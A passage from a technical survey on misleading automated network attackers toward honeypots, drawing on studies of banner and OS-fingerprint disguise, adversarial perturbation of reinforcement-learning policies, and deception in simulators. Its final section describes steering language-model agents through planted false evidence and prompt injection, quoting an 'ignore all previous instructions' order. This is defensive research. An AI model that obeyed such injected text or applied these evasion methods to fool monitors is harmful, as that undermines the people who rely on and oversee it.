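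The main result has another possible explanation, because the disguises changed how often an exploit worked. An exploit succeeded every time on a default honeypot, 40% of the time on a disguised honeypot or an ordinary real machine, and 80% of the time on a disguised real machine. Participants could try again after a failure, and the share of attacks included failed attempts. If participants had picked machines at random and repeated each exploit until it worked, honeypots would have received 29% of the attempts in the default condition, 50% in the one-sided condition and 67% in the two-sided condition, the same order as in the experiment. At least part of the increase may therefore reflect repeated attempts on the same honeypots. Those attempts would still waste an attacker's time, but they would not mean that the disguise had changed anyone's choice of target.

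More than half of the participants said afterwards that an exploit's publication date had influenced their choice of target, as had the output of a honeypot-detection command with a stated reliability of only 50%. About 10% mentioned reply times. In HackIT, an obsolete system was a sign of a honeypot, whereas the attacker in the three-host example found an outdated version attractive. The same feature can therefore have a positive weight for one attacker and a negative weight for another. An attacker might also like one old flaw but distrust a machine with five of them. A weighted sum of features cannot represent that preference, but a neural score can.

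## Making the change visible to a scanner: banners, fingerprints, timing and network maps

The plan for the credit bureau disguises a Windows mail server as a Linux machine by changing a few entries in a table. On a real network, the defender has no "operating system" entry to change and can alter only packets, text and delays.

A calculated change to a list of features does not determine one particular change to the real object. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) calls this the inverse feature-mapping problem and sets out constraints on the real change. The two that matter most on a network are that services must keep working and that a machine's features must agree with one another.

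Features are also linked. Editing one banner changes several entries at once, whereas changing the apparent operating system may take a dozen separate edits. It is therefore more natural to measure the perturbation budget by whole disguises than by single entries.

### Banner text

Banners are easy to fake on a honeypot, but real devices are harder to disguise because people and other programs read the same text. A security camera's banner, for example, can include its whole login page, which the owner expects to look normal.

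*Obfuscating IoT Device Scanning Activity via Adversarial Example Generation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents BANADV, a system that computes adversarial examples for the banners of internet-connected devices such as cameras, routers and printers. The edits should leave the page looking the same to a person.

BANADV first finds the words that matter most to the scanner's model. It removes one word at a time and measures how far the model's confidence in the correct label falls:

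S(w) = F_y(x) − F_y(x without w)

Here x is the banner, y is the correct label and F_y is the model's confidence in that label. If the model is 97% confident that a banner comes from a certain camera, but only 60% confident without the word "dcs-932l", that word scores 0.37. BANADV focuses on the 20 words with the highest scores.

It takes replacements for these words from two collections:

- The semantic space lists the words that most influence the model for each product, about 18 per product on average. A replacement might be the model number of a similar camera, such as "dcs-930l".
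- The visual-similarity space contains edits that people are unlikely to notice. BANADV can replace a Latin "a" with the Cyrillic letter that looks the same, insert an invisible space that splits a word in two, or store letters in reverse order with control characters that display them normally.

The position of a word determines which edits BANADV can make. It leaves page tags, styles and scripts alone, because changing them could break the page. In titles, headings and links, it uses only the visual edits. In less prominent text, such as comments and the line that names the server software, it can use words from the semantic space. It then tries combinations until the label changes or 20 rounds have passed, keeping the edits that most reduce the model's confidence. The edited banner must stay at least 85% similar to the original.

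Many scanners match banners against fixed patterns instead of using a model, so they give no confidence scores. For these scanners, BANADV labels the banner with a surrogate model, then replaces words associated with that label.

Li and colleagues tested the system on 179,000 real banners, covering 10 device types, 41 manufacturers and 692 products. The learned scanners were two kinds of neural network, which correctly identified 94.5% to 98.3% of the original banners. The matching-based scanner was Li and colleagues' own program, which used 287 patterns from nmap and ZMap (a tool for scanning the whole internet) and 37,903 text strings from a research tool called ARE. The table shows how often the edited banners caused a wrong identification. A change of 0 means the edited banner is identical to the original, and 1 means the two have no words in common.

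| Label | Success, learned scanners | Average change | Success, matching-based scanner | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device type | 67% | 0.13 | 65% | 0.30 |
| Manufacturer | 78% | 0.14 | 69% | 0.23 |
| Product | 81% | 0.07 | 78% | 0.10 |

The paper's abstract gives a success rate of at least 80%, but only one of the six results, 80.84% for product labels on the learned scanners, reaches that level.

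Even that result depends on querying the scanner many times and seeing its confidence scores, which a defender can't do with an intruder's private model. BANADV averaged between 100 and 194 queries per banner against the learned scanners and received a score each time. Banners computed against a learned scanner fooled the matching-based one only 17% of the time. Random word changes fooled it 52% of the time but visibly altered the page. A defender therefore needs to know at least which kind of scanner to expect.

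A wrong label may not protect the device either. The most common product error was mistaking TP-Link's TL-WR841ND router for the related TL-WR941ND. Related products can share flaws, so an attacker with the wrong model number might still choose an exploit that works.

Attackers can also clean the text before reading it. In one test, the edits reduced a scanner's accuracy to 22%, and removing suspicious characters and irrelevant text raised it to only 46%. However, an attacker could treat the characters as a warning, since stray Cyrillic letters would be unusual on an English login page.

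BANADV disguises devices but does not by itself steer attackers to a honeypot. Its changes are untargeted, and an attacker who fails to recognise a camera may move on to another real machine. To misdirect the attacker, the defender would also need a honeypot with a more attractive banner.

### Operating-system replies

A fingerprinting tool reads the window size, which is the amount of data a machine offers to accept at once, and the time to live (TTL), a counter that each router on the path reduces by one. According to *Application of Tabular Transformer Architectures for Operating System Fingerprinting* (2025), these two values usually identify only a broad family of systems. Adding details such as the connection options narrows the result.

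Defenders have long been able to fake these values. Honeyd, a honeypot program from the early 2000s, simulates many hosts and shapes each one's packets to match a chosen operating system, or "personality". Other tools disguise real machines. Miyamoto (2026), in *Anti OS Fingerprinting, Revisited*, describes an add-on for the FreeBSD operating system that changes packets as they enter and leave. The Windows personality includes these changes:

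| Detail | FreeBSD | With the Windows personality |
|---|---|---|
| Starting TTL | 64 | 128 |
| Packet identification number | 0 on many packets | Counts upward |
| Reply to a packet with no flags set | None | A refusal |
| Timestamps when opening a connection | Offered | Not offered |

When the machine had no disguise, nmap's first guess was an old version of Android. When it used the Windows personality, nmap reported an exact match for Windows, the same result as for a real Windows 11 machine, and did so in all 200 repeat scans. Two passive fingerprinting methods also gave identical results for the disguised and real machines. However, Miyamoto had adjusted the personality until these tools gave matching results for that particular Windows machine, so the test does not show how well the disguise would work against other tools.

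nmap found no exact match for a real Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9.9 machine, and its best guess scored 97%. After Miyamoto changed one timestamp setting on the Linux personality to follow nmap's database, nmap reported an exact match, so the imitation fitted the database better than the real system did. Matching the database might suit a defender who wants a definite "Linux" in the attacker's records, but a honeypot meant to resemble the real servers around it should copy those servers. Miyamoto did not study which works better.

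An observer who timed the replies could tell the imitation from the real Windows machine. Each new connection starts counting its data from an initial sequence number. On the real machine, after an unusually large first jump, this number grew by between about 276,000 and 398,000 per second from one probe to the next. On the imitation, the rate stayed between 333,242 and 333,375. The disguise is easier to spot when a machine sends Windows packets but its applications plainly run on another operating system.

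Disguises can also damage the service. Miyamoto's add-on must translate the imitated sequence numbers throughout each connection, so those connections break if the administrator unloads it. Miyamoto also recounts a 2008 experiment by Mimura and Nakamura, in which a router removed identifying details from the traffic of machines behind it. Incoming transfers to one Linux machine slowed from 16 to 5.8 megabytes per second because the router deleted an option that speeds up connections. *Attack Graph Obfuscation* (2019) likewise states that it is hard to change enough of an operating system's behaviour to fool an attacker while keeping the system stable.

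*SoFI* (Han et al., 2025) computes adversarial examples for these packets. Han et al. object that earlier techniques produced invalid packets by replacing one system's values with another's, and they make only changes that the network standards allow. As Miyamoto notes, their method aims to make the system unidentifiable and does not imitate a chosen one. It therefore has the same limitation as BANADV for misdirection.

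### Agreement between protocols

A scanner can compare the operating system suggested by packet headers with evidence from other protocols. Anderson and McGrew (2017), in *OS Fingerprinting*, tested a classifier that combined packet headers, the opening messages of encrypted (TLS) connections, and the text with which web software identifies itself in HTTP. They used six days of traffic from a company network with about 3,000 active machines. By combining everything a machine sent in an hour, the classifier identified the exact operating-system version 97.5% of the time.

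Anderson and McGrew then altered the test data so that Windows machines looked like Macs, and Apple devices looked like Windows machines. Changing up to 75% of the fingerprints from a single protocol had almost no effect on the combined classifier. Its accuracy was still 76% when every packet-header fingerprint was changed, and 92% when every HTTP fingerprint was changed. Changing fingerprints from all three protocols was much more effective at fooling the classifier. Accuracy was 95% when a quarter of all the fingerprints were false, but poor when half or more were.

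The classifier listened passively to traffic from computers and phones in everyday use. An attacker who scans a quiet server has less to compare, so a partial disguise may go undetected for longer. Even so, a machine disguised as Windows should have Windows-like packets, banners and encryption settings, not just one of them.

### Reply time

A defender on a network can delay a machine's reply but can't make it reply faster than it already does, whereas in the feature deception problem a reply time can move in either direction.

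Suppose replies on a network take about 1 millisecond for each router on the path. A honeypot that takes 2.4 milliseconds to reply cannot appear to be one or two routers away, but it can appear to be three routers away if the defender adds 0.6 milliseconds. The TTL must also fall by three, or it will not match the delay.

*Deceiving Network Reconnaissance Using SDN-Based Virtual Topologies* (Achleitner, La Porta and colleagues, 2017) uses this method in its Reconnaissance Deception System (RDS), which mixes real machines and honeypots in a simulated network. RDS measures the real delays, calculates how much to add for each apparent distance, and varies the added delay at random so it doesn't look artificial.

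In one test, a simulated subnetwork contained 45 honeypots and 5 real machines. The real machines replied faster, and standard statistical outlier tests could identify them. After RDS adjusted the delays, the same tests could no longer distinguish the two groups.

The added delay also affects legitimate users. *Cyber Deception* (Achleitner, La Porta and colleagues, 2016) describes an earlier version of RDS that left the delays out for this reason. That version added only 0.2 milliseconds per flow of packets on average, but an attacker could in theory have used reply times to map the real network.

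### Falsely open ports

A defender can also use Portspoof, a free tool described in *Fooling Nmap and Metasploit* (Reed, 2020), to make every port on a machine look open and give each one a false banner. A scan for service versions on the 1,000 most common ports then takes 12.5 minutes per machine. Scanning fifty machines one after another would take more than ten hours, though nmap can scan several at once.

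The trick is easy to notice, because ordinary machines don't offer 1,000 services. If all the machines look the same, the attacker also has no reason to prefer one over another. For misdirection, it makes more sense to open a few ports that suit the disguise, such as the file-sharing ports on a machine made to look like Windows.

Some scanners test for the flaw itself as well as checking the version number. To pass such tests, Reed wrote a program that imitates a vulnerable version of Samba, a file-sharing service. nmap's vulnerability test identified it as vulnerable, and the attack toolkit Metasploit behaved as if an exploit had succeeded. Reed had no experience with the file-sharing protocol, and getting it to work took about three months of full-time work. The imitation needs fresh timestamps and random values instead of recorded ones, and it should even reproduce the real service's bugs.

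### False views of the network

RDS can change the apparent layout of the whole network. It uses software-defined networking, in which a central program controls how switches forward traffic. Each computer receives its own virtual view, with false addresses, false routers and many honeypots. One honeypot server can appear at many addresses. If an attacker takes over a computer, scans from there show only that computer's view. Roy and colleagues list other systems that give each computer a separate view, including CINDAM and ACyDS.

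The false view must stay consistent under several kinds of check. RDS answers requests that look for nearby machines, and it imitates the routers that a route-tracing tool would normally detect. It must also correct error messages, because each contains a copy of the packet that caused the error, and that copy would otherwise reveal real addresses. RDS also supplies name records that match the false view, so legitimate users can still find servers by name.

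Hundreds of nmap scans matched the virtual views exactly, and Degreaser, a tool for detecting network deception, labeled none of the machines as decoys. Achleitner and colleagues then measured how long five scanning strategies took to find the real machines in an emulated company network. The strategies included trying addresses at random, in order, and near the attacker's own address.

| Virtual network | Search time compared with the real network | Added time |
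|---|---|---|
| 12 subnetworks, up to 25 machines in each | 10 times as long | About 40 minutes |
| 25 subnetworks, up to 45 machines in each | 22 times as long | About 100 minutes |

In further tests, with large virtual networks and real machines at addresses far from the attacker's own, the search took up to 115 times as long.

These figures measure how long the attacker took to find real machines, not whether it preferred the honeypots. Most of the delay comes from having more addresses to search. The scanners also followed fixed procedures rather than a learned policy for choosing targets. Virtual views could support misdirection if the defender also made some of the honeypots especially attractive, but this experiment did not test this.

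### False attack paths

Reed argues that advanced attackers inside a network often avoid noisy scans and follow evidence from one machine to the next, so they may miss honeypots that nothing points to. A false attack path provides evidence that points to the honeypot.

The tool BloodHound maps routes through a Windows network to powerful accounts. Its companion, SharpHound, collects the data by querying the network's central directory and individual machines about accounts, permissions and current logins. The patent application *How to Confuse Adversarial Environment Mapping Tools* (2023) describes a way to give SharpHound false answers. The defender places entries for "trap servers" in the network. When SharpHound queries one, the replies suggest that any ordinary user can administer it and that an account with control over the whole network is logged in there.

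BloodHound then displays a short route in which an attacker uses any ordinary account to enter the trap server, steals the powerful account's credentials, and goes on to the real target. The route is fake, but its first stop is a real server that alerts the defender when the attacker connects.

This comes closer to misdirection than giving the scanner more to search, because it changes the apparent value of a particular route. In the earlier planning example, a file server worth 100 had an expected gain of 31, with success chances of 0.8 and 0.5 for the two steps. A false route with a 0.9 chance of success at each step would have an expected gain of 0.9 × 0.9 × 100 − 5 − 0.9 × 5, or 71.5, so the planner would prefer it.

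The patent application gives no measurements, so it is unclear how often attackers would follow such a route. The replies also have to agree across several Windows protocols. If one reply places the powerful account on the trap server but another record shows that the account has never logged in, a careful attacker has reason to doubt the route.

### Side effects on legitimate scanning

The defender's own tools receive the same false replies. If a disguise hides outdated software on a real server, a vulnerability scanner that relies on banners will miss it too, and the server may go unpatched. A honeypot with an invented severity of 9.8 will appear near the top of the repair list. Administrators who check their network with BloodHound would find a dangerous route that doesn't exist.

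Passive monitoring has the same problem. Anderson and McGrew's classifier could tell vulnerable operating-system versions from up-to-date ones with 98% accuracy, which would help administrators find machines that need an update. A disguise that fooled an attacker's version of this classifier would also fool the administrators' version.

Achleitner and colleagues note that false views of the network also interfere with programs that look for services automatically or share work among nearby machines. Operators must identify and exempt the machines that need an accurate view, but an attacker who takes over one of these machines will see the real network.

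Another option is a vulnerability scanner that logs in to each machine and reads the list of installed software instead of relying on banners. The defender can also keep a list of disguises and use it to correct the scan results. That list needs strong protection, because an attacker who obtained it would know exactly which machines are fake.

Outsiders are harder to accommodate. Li and colleagues warn that altered banners can hinder security researchers who use scans to find threats. For example, a researcher searching the internet for cameras with a newly discovered flaw could miss the disguised ones, and their owners might never receive a warning.

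## Steering reinforcement-learning and planning agents over many steps

In the feature deception problem, an attacker chooses once from one set of records. A reinforcement-learning attacker makes many choices, and each one changes what it sees next. For example, after taking over a mail server, it can scan machines it couldn't reach before. A false record may therefore have its main effect several steps later.

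Most research on misleading reinforcement-learning policies uses video games and simulated robots. Researchers make a small change to an image or sensor reading, usually to make the policy fail at its task. A defender would instead change scan results, with the more specific aim of leading the attacker to the honeypot.

### Changing a single observation

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, took policies trained on four Atari games and altered each image before the policy received it. They used one gradient step:

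δ = ε × sign(∇J), where J = −ln π(a\*|x)

Here x is the image, a\* is the policy's most likely action, and π(a\*|x) is the probability that it takes that action. Every pixel moves by ε in the direction that makes a\* less likely. A policy trained by Q-learning always takes the action with the highest value, so small changes to the image usually leave its action probabilities at 0 or 1, and the gradient is zero. For these policies, Huang and colleagues first used a softmax to convert the values into probabilities.

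In many cases, a change of ε = 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1 cut the policy's score by half or more. Storing the image in the usual 8-bit format erases a change that small.

This step pushes the policy away from its preferred action without controlling what it does instead. A defender who wants the attacker to take a particular action t, such as attacking the honeypot, can move each feature in the direction that makes t more likely:

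δ = ε × sign(∇ ln π(t|x))

Suppose an attacker values an attack on a server at 9.0 and one on a honeypot at 8.4. The honeypot's record has three numeric features. Raising each by one unit would change the honeypot's value by +4, −2 and +1 respectively, without affecting the server's. If the defender moves each feature by 0.1 in the direction that raises the honeypot's value, that value rises by 0.1 × (4 + 2 + 1) = 0.7, to 9.1, and exceeds the server's. If the defender instead puts the same total change of 0.3 into the first feature alone, the honeypot's value rises by 1.2.

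Huang and colleagues also tested this concentrated approach, which lowered scores the most for a given budget. In one Pong example, the best change was to draw a fake ball below the real one. Concentrated changes suit networks because replacing one banner is much easier than adjusting every entry by a hundredth.

### The state-adversarial decision process

The standard model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability p(s′|s, a) that action a leads from state s to state s′, a reward R, and a discount γ. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) extend this to a state-adversarial Markov decision process by adding a set B(s) of false states that the crafter may show when the true state is s. B(s) serves as the perturbation budget.

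The policy chooses its action from the false state, but the environment continues from the true one. For instance, if a patched server's banner advertises an old flaw, the attacker may try the matching exploit, but it will fail. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026), a paper on training policies to resist falsified states, also separates the state the policy sees from the true state.

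For a fixed policy π, the lowest total reward that a crafter can force from state s is

V(s) = min over s̃ in B(s) of Σ_a π(a|s̃) × Σ_s′ p(s′|s, a) × (R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′))

For each true state, the crafter works out how the policy would act on every permitted false state s̃ and picks the one that leads to the least reward. Because V appears on both sides of the formula, the crafter starts with a guess for V and applies the formula repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues prove that this converges to the correct V.

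A defender can replace the attacker's reward with the defender's own loss, which is low when the attacker reaches a honeypot. *RAT* (2024), a study of how to steer policies toward chosen behaviour, shows that once the policy is fixed, choosing which false states to present to it is an ordinary Markov decision process, with the false states as actions. A defender who had a copy of the attacker's policy could therefore use reinforcement learning to find the best false records.

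A small invented network shows why the steps need to be planned together. The attacker starts at a workstation and moves to either a print server or a file server. From the file server, it has a 10% chance of moving to a honeypot and otherwise attacks the payroll server. From the print server, its chance of choosing the honeypot depends on the records it sees there.

| Records the defender falsifies | Chance of choosing the print server | Chance of going from there to the honeypot | Overall chance of reaching the honeypot |
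|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 30% | 14% |
| Those seen from the workstation | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Those seen from the print server | 20% | 90% | 26% |
| Both | 50% | 90% | 50% |

The two changes add 6 and 12 percentage points separately, but 36 together. A defender who evaluated each change alone would underestimate the value of making the print server attractive.

In the model, the crafter has more freedom than most defenders do. It can choose a different false state for each true state, for instance after the attacker takes over another machine, whereas a fixed banner looks the same at every stage of an attack. Achleitner and colleagues' deception system gives defenders some of this freedom, because the network view it shows the attacker depends on which computer the attacker scans from.

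A honeypot not only falsifies an observation but also adds a machine that the attacker can act on. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats the environment and the observations as separate points of attack. Misdirection uses both, since the defender adds a honeypot to the environment and then alters the attacker's observations to make the honeypot attractive.

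Some policies are harder to mislead than others. Zhang and colleagues prove that false states can lower a policy's expected reward by at most

2 × (1 + γ/(1 − γ)²) × R_max × D

where R_max is the size of the largest possible reward and D is the greatest shift in the policy's action probabilities that a permitted false state can cause. With γ at 0.9, the factor in front of R_max × D is 182, so the bound says little unless D is very small. But if the policy ignores its observations and acts at random, D is zero and false observations have no effect at all. In a three-state example from the paper, false observations reduce the reward of the normally optimal policy to nothing, while a random policy keeps all of its reward.

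### Choosing which steps to change

Altering every observation is wasteful and easier to notice. In Pong, a wrong move matters when the ball is close to the paddle and hardly at all when it is far away. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, propose a "strategically-timed attack" that changes the image only when the policy has a strong preference. They measure this with

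c(s) = max π(a|s) − min π(a|s)

which is the gap between the probabilities of the most and least preferred actions. The crafter acts only when c exceeds a threshold. Across five Atari games, changing 25% of the images on average reduced the score as much as changing all of them.

For a network attacker with softmax probabilities, three hosts valued at 10, 3 and 2 give a c of almost 1, while hosts valued at 5.1, 5.0 and 4.9 give only 0.07. By this measure, the defender should concentrate on the first set. However, a strong preference is harder to reverse, and while Lin and colleagues could adjust thousands of pixels, a defender may have only a few believable banners. A near-tie can be a better place to use them if one option leads toward a honeypot and the other toward the payroll server.

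The defender also rarely knows which step the attacker has reached, so timing on a network mostly means deciding in advance which machines' records to change.

### Leading the attacker to a chosen machine

Lin and colleagues' second method, the "enchanting attack", comes closer to misdirection because it leads the policy to a state that the crafter has chosen. It repeats four steps:

1. A prediction model, trained on video of the game, forecasts the state that would follow from any sequence of actions.
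2. A planner samples 2,000 action sequences, keeps the 400 that end closest to the chosen state, and samples again from patterns in those 400. After several rounds, it selects the best sequence.
3. The crafter alters the current image so that the policy takes the first action in that sequence.
4. The game moves on, and the crafter plans again from the new state in case the policy did something else.

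In three of the five games, the attack brought the policy to the chosen state more than 70% of the time when that state was up to about 40 steps away. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where randomly appearing enemies made the forecasts less accurate. Lin and colleagues generated each target state by playing random actions from the starting point, so the policy could always reach it in principle.

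A defender has the advantage of knowing the network's layout and where each exploit would lead, but forecasts can still go wrong when exploits fail or users switch machines off. The fourth step is the hardest to carry over because the defender has to detect the attacker and track its position to plan again. A defender who only sets banners and lures in advance must choose a route that still works if the attacker makes an unexpected move.

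Pushing the attacker away from its preferred action at every step can even backfire. In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues (2021) construct a grid in which the routes to the best and worst outcomes share a square. Disrupting the policy's move on that square also keeps it away from the worst outcome. Similarly, if the only way to a honeypot runs through a real gateway, a defender should leave the gateway attractive.

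Their alternative has two stages. The crafter first trains a "deceptive policy" that seeks the worst outcome, then alters the observations so that the original policy's action probabilities come as close as possible to the deceptive policy's. In most of the Atari games and simulated robot tasks they tried, this lowered rewards more than earlier methods did. A defender could similarly train a simulated attacker with a reward for reaching the honeypot, then look for false records that make the real attacker imitate the simulated one.

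### When the defender does not have the policy

All of these methods need the policy, or at least a good copy of it. Huang and colleagues tested attacks without either by computing changes on one policy and applying them to another that had learned the same game, with either the same training method or a different one. The changes became less effective as the two policies had less in common, but in most games they still lowered the score considerably. Concentrated changes transferred best. For most combinations of game and training method, they worked nearly as well across training methods as with full access to the policy.

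Adversarial inputs can transfer very unevenly between policies. *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers* (2020) compares policies that control the same simulated one-legged hopping robot. Of the adversarial states found for a policy trained with the PPO algorithm, 98% also worked against one trained with the A2C algorithm, but only 13% of those found for the A2C policy worked against the PPO policy. A defender who tests false records on one surrogate could therefore badly misjudge how well they will work on an intruder.

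To train a surrogate, the defender needs a simulated network or records of real attacks. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the first approach, building a substitute policy by interacting with the unaltered environment. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) takes the second, training its surrogate on recordings of the task. These recordings may come from a different policy, and the method never queries the policy under attack. Honeypot logs could supply such recordings, although they would show how attackers behave on honeypots, not on real servers.

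In the closest network example, the attacker deceives the defender, the reverse of the usual roles in this subject. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence* (Han, Hubczenko and colleagues, 2019) studies an intruder who falsifies the observations that a network owner's learning software receives. The software protects a critical server on an emulated 100-node network by isolating compromised machines or moving the server. It receives a list of on/off values showing which nodes are compromised and which links are working.

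A gradient step is of little use with on/off values, so the intruder tries the possible false readings one at a time. It keeps those that most reduce the apparent value of the software's best action, up to two false alarms and two missed compromises per step. The intruder sees only 34 or 51 of the nodes and trains its surrogate on that part of the network. The false readings worked whether or not the software was trained with the same method as the surrogate, and they were generally more effective when the intruder saw more of the network. In the most severe setting, the intruder took the critical server in almost every run.

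A defender, who has a complete view of the network, could search through permitted banners in the same way. But Han and colleagues' intruder tampered with the software while it was still learning, and a defender can rarely do that to an attacker's software.

### Learning among decoys and being misled after training

A policy trained among decoys can learn to avoid them. *GAIL-PT* (2022) describes an automated penetration tester that practises on a small simulated network for 20,000 rounds. It earns 100 points for taking over the sensitive machine and a negative reward for falling into the honeypot. The tester learns to go around the honeypot, though it might well have fallen into it in the first round and might still fall into one placed elsewhere.

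A crafter can also corrupt training. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes earlier work in which false rewards caused Q-learning agents to learn a policy that suited the crafter. This attack requires access to the training process.

An attacker usually arrives with a policy that it learned elsewhere. If that policy stays fixed, the attacker will respond to the same misleading record in the same way each time, apart from any randomness in its choices, and misdirection exploits this predictability. An experiment in which the attacker spends hundreds of rounds learning the defender's network measures how much decoys slow learning and how well the attacker adapts to them, rather than how well misdirection works against a fixed policy.

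### Decoys and honeypots in CyberBattleSim

CyberBattleSim is a network simulator that Microsoft released in April 2021 for training automated attackers. It had no deceptive elements until Walter, Ferguson-Walter and Ridley (2021), in *Incorporating Deception into CyberBattleSim for Autonomous Defense*, added three kinds to one of its example networks, which has nine real nodes:

- **Decoys** look like copies of real nodes, but every attempt to connect to them fails.
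- **Honeypots** also look like copies of real nodes. The attacker can take them over, but finds only fake credentials and links there.
- **Honeytokens** are those fake credentials and links, which lead nowhere.

The attacker receives a reward or penalty after each action:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Meets the winning condition | +5,000 |
| Takes control of a real node | +1,000 |
| Uses an exploit that works | +50 |
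| Takes control of a honeypot | 0 |
| Repeats a mistake | −1 |
| Tries a wrong password or a fake credential | −10 |
| Touches a decoy or honeypot for the first time | −100 |

Walter and colleagues tested four attackers. The first used deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the value of each action, and the second used Q-learning with a table of those values. The third tried any unused credential before doing anything else, and the fourth chose valid actions at random. Each attacker had up to 5,000 steps per episode, with no active defender to evict it.

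In the main results, the attacker won by taking over every real node. Walter and colleagues added decoys or honeypots one at a time, beginning near the attacker's starting point.

| Attacker | Wins with decoys | Wins with honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning with a table | 65.04% | 27.36% |
| Random | 59.08% | 18.92% |
| Deep Q-learning | 58.64% | 18.68% |
| Credentials first | 0% | 0% |

The paper does not state what these percentages average over. Each is a whole multiple of 1/2,500, which would fit ten settings (zero to nine decoys or honeypots) with 250 episodes each. If so, they combine results from networks full of decoys with results from a network that has none, and early episodes with later ones in which the attacker has had more practice. The credentials-first attacker would then have failed even on the network without deception, so its 0% score would not be evidence that decoys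 work.

The text gives no win rate for a network without decoys, so the fall from that baseline is unknown. Replacing decoys with honeypots reduced the deep Q-learning attacker's win rate by 40.0 percentage points and the random attacker's by 40.2.

The random attacker lost because honeypots gave it more useless actions to choose from. They could not have misled it about which node to attack, since it ignores what the nodes look like. If an attacker has 10 useful actions and honeypots add 30 useless ones, a random choice is useful only a quarter of the time, and 5,000 steps may no longer be enough to win.

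The same explanation is enough to explain the deep Q-learning attacker's results. That attacker also explored by choosing actions at random, at a rate that started at 90% and never fell below 10%. The results therefore show that honeypots absorb an attacker's actions, but they give no evidence that a learned policy was fooled. Walter and colleagues did not craft any features to fool one.

The rewards also gave the attackers little reason to be careful. Touching all nine decoys once loses an attacker 900 points, less than the reward for one real node. The table-based attacker had a discount factor of 0.015, so a reward of 1,000 one step later was worth only 15. It was the most successful of the four even though it hardly looked ahead.

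Decoys and honeypots also hindered the attacker more when they were near its starting point than when they were near the end of its route. In tests with a single decoy, copies of the third and sixth nodes on the route affected the two attackers that relied on a table or on credentials. Copies of the first, third and sixth nodes affected the deep Q-learning attacker. Walter and colleagues describe the experiment as a "sanity check" with no unexpected findings. Its main contribution was a simulator that others could use for harder tests.

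### Mirage and attackers that plan

A planner chooses its next action by calculation instead of by learned values, so a defender can aim at the calculation. Mirage, a system for testing deceptions against automated attackers, takes this approach with real software on a small Windows network in Amazon's cloud. The attackers run on Caldera, a platform that imitates known intruders, and use one of three planners:

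- **Batch** carries out every available action.
- **Look-Ahead** adds up the discounted rewards of possible action sequences, up to a maximum length, and takes the first action of the best one.
- **Guided** builds an attack graph and takes the action closest to the goal on the shortest path.

Mirage's developers assumed that any automated attacker would try to limit the options it considers, replan as it learns more, and work toward a definite goal. They designed three file-based deceptions to interfere with this. File Facade gives the planner more information to consider. Sneaky Files puts files with inconsistent names in a bait folder, so that attempts to copy them sometimes fail. Black Hole blocks the folder where the attacker collects stolen files before sending them out.

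The developers ran 72 attacks, three for each combination of attacker type (a data thief or a ransomware program), planner (one of the three), and condition (one of the three deceptions or no deception). Every deception hindered the planners. File Facade made Guided and Look-Ahead spend much longer planning, and in the data-theft attacks the deceptions caused many more of these two planners' actions to fail. Three runs per combination are too few to measure the size of these effects precisely.

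Mirage shows that deceptions can waste a planner's time and actions, but it had no honeypot machines and did not measure which machine the attacker chose. The planners' designs suggest how misdirection might work. Guided follows the shortest path, so a false shortcut through a honeypot should attract it. Look-Ahead would ignore even a valuable-looking lure beyond the planner's maximum length, so the defender would need to place one close to the attacker's current position.

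The developers later tested a reinforcement-learning attacker in a simulation of a similar network. Each training run took about 37 minutes and averaged 5,489 practice attacks. Black Hole and Sneaky Files both reduced the attacker's reward. With Black Hole, the attacker learned to abandon the blocked route, which shortened its attacks. With Sneaky Files, it could not learn to shorten its attacks any further.

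This attacker trained with the deceptions already in place, so the test does not show how an already trained policy would react to them. It observed only its own past actions, though a filter also removed impossible actions from its options. It chose only the type of action, such as copying a file, and a random draw then picked the file or machine, so a more attractive banner could not have made it favor one machine over another.

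### The missing end-to-end test

In Ouwehand's (2026) Leiden University bachelor's thesis, *Adversarial Honeypot Detection and Deployment with Reinforcement Learning*, a defender can change what a trained attacker observes. The attacker probes each machine in a simulated network and labels it as real or as a honeypot. Its accuracy fell from 91.64% to 77% when a second trained program altered the machines' banners, timing and other features. These figures measure how well the attacker recognises honeypots, which matters for misdirection, but the attacker never had to choose a machine to attack.

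No published study appears to have taken a fully trained reinforcement-learning attack policy, changed its scan data within realistic limits, and measured how many more of its attacks go to honeypots. Such a study would need to compare crafted honeypots with ordinary ones, and crafted changes with random changes of the same size. It should also include an attacker that acts at random. If honeypots received more attacks from the trained policy but not from the random attacker, the crafted features would be the likely cause.

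The closest experiments use a different kind of attacker. *AgentTrap* (2026) and *AgentSnare* (2026) describe defences that send false responses to autonomous penetration-testing agents as they probe a website, to lead them away from the real target and toward decoys.

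## Steering language-model agents with false evidence and injected instructions

A language-model agent's context window, the text that the model can take into account at one time, holds banners, web pages and files alongside the operator's task and the agent's earlier reasoning. The model predicts each new token (a word or part of a word) from all the tokens before it:

P(t_(n+1) | t_1, t_2, …, t_n)

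This formula does not distinguish the operator's instructions from data written by others. Developers train models to treat the two differently, but the defender's text can still affect anything the agent writes next, including its next command.

### False evidence and injected orders

A defender can write text that steers an agent through false evidence or prompt injection. False evidence is a misleading statement about the network, such as a log entry recording that an administrator logged in from a honeypot's address. An agent that believes the entry may attack the honeypot to pursue its own goal. With prompt injection, the defender gives the agent an order, such as to ignore all previous instructions and connect to that address.

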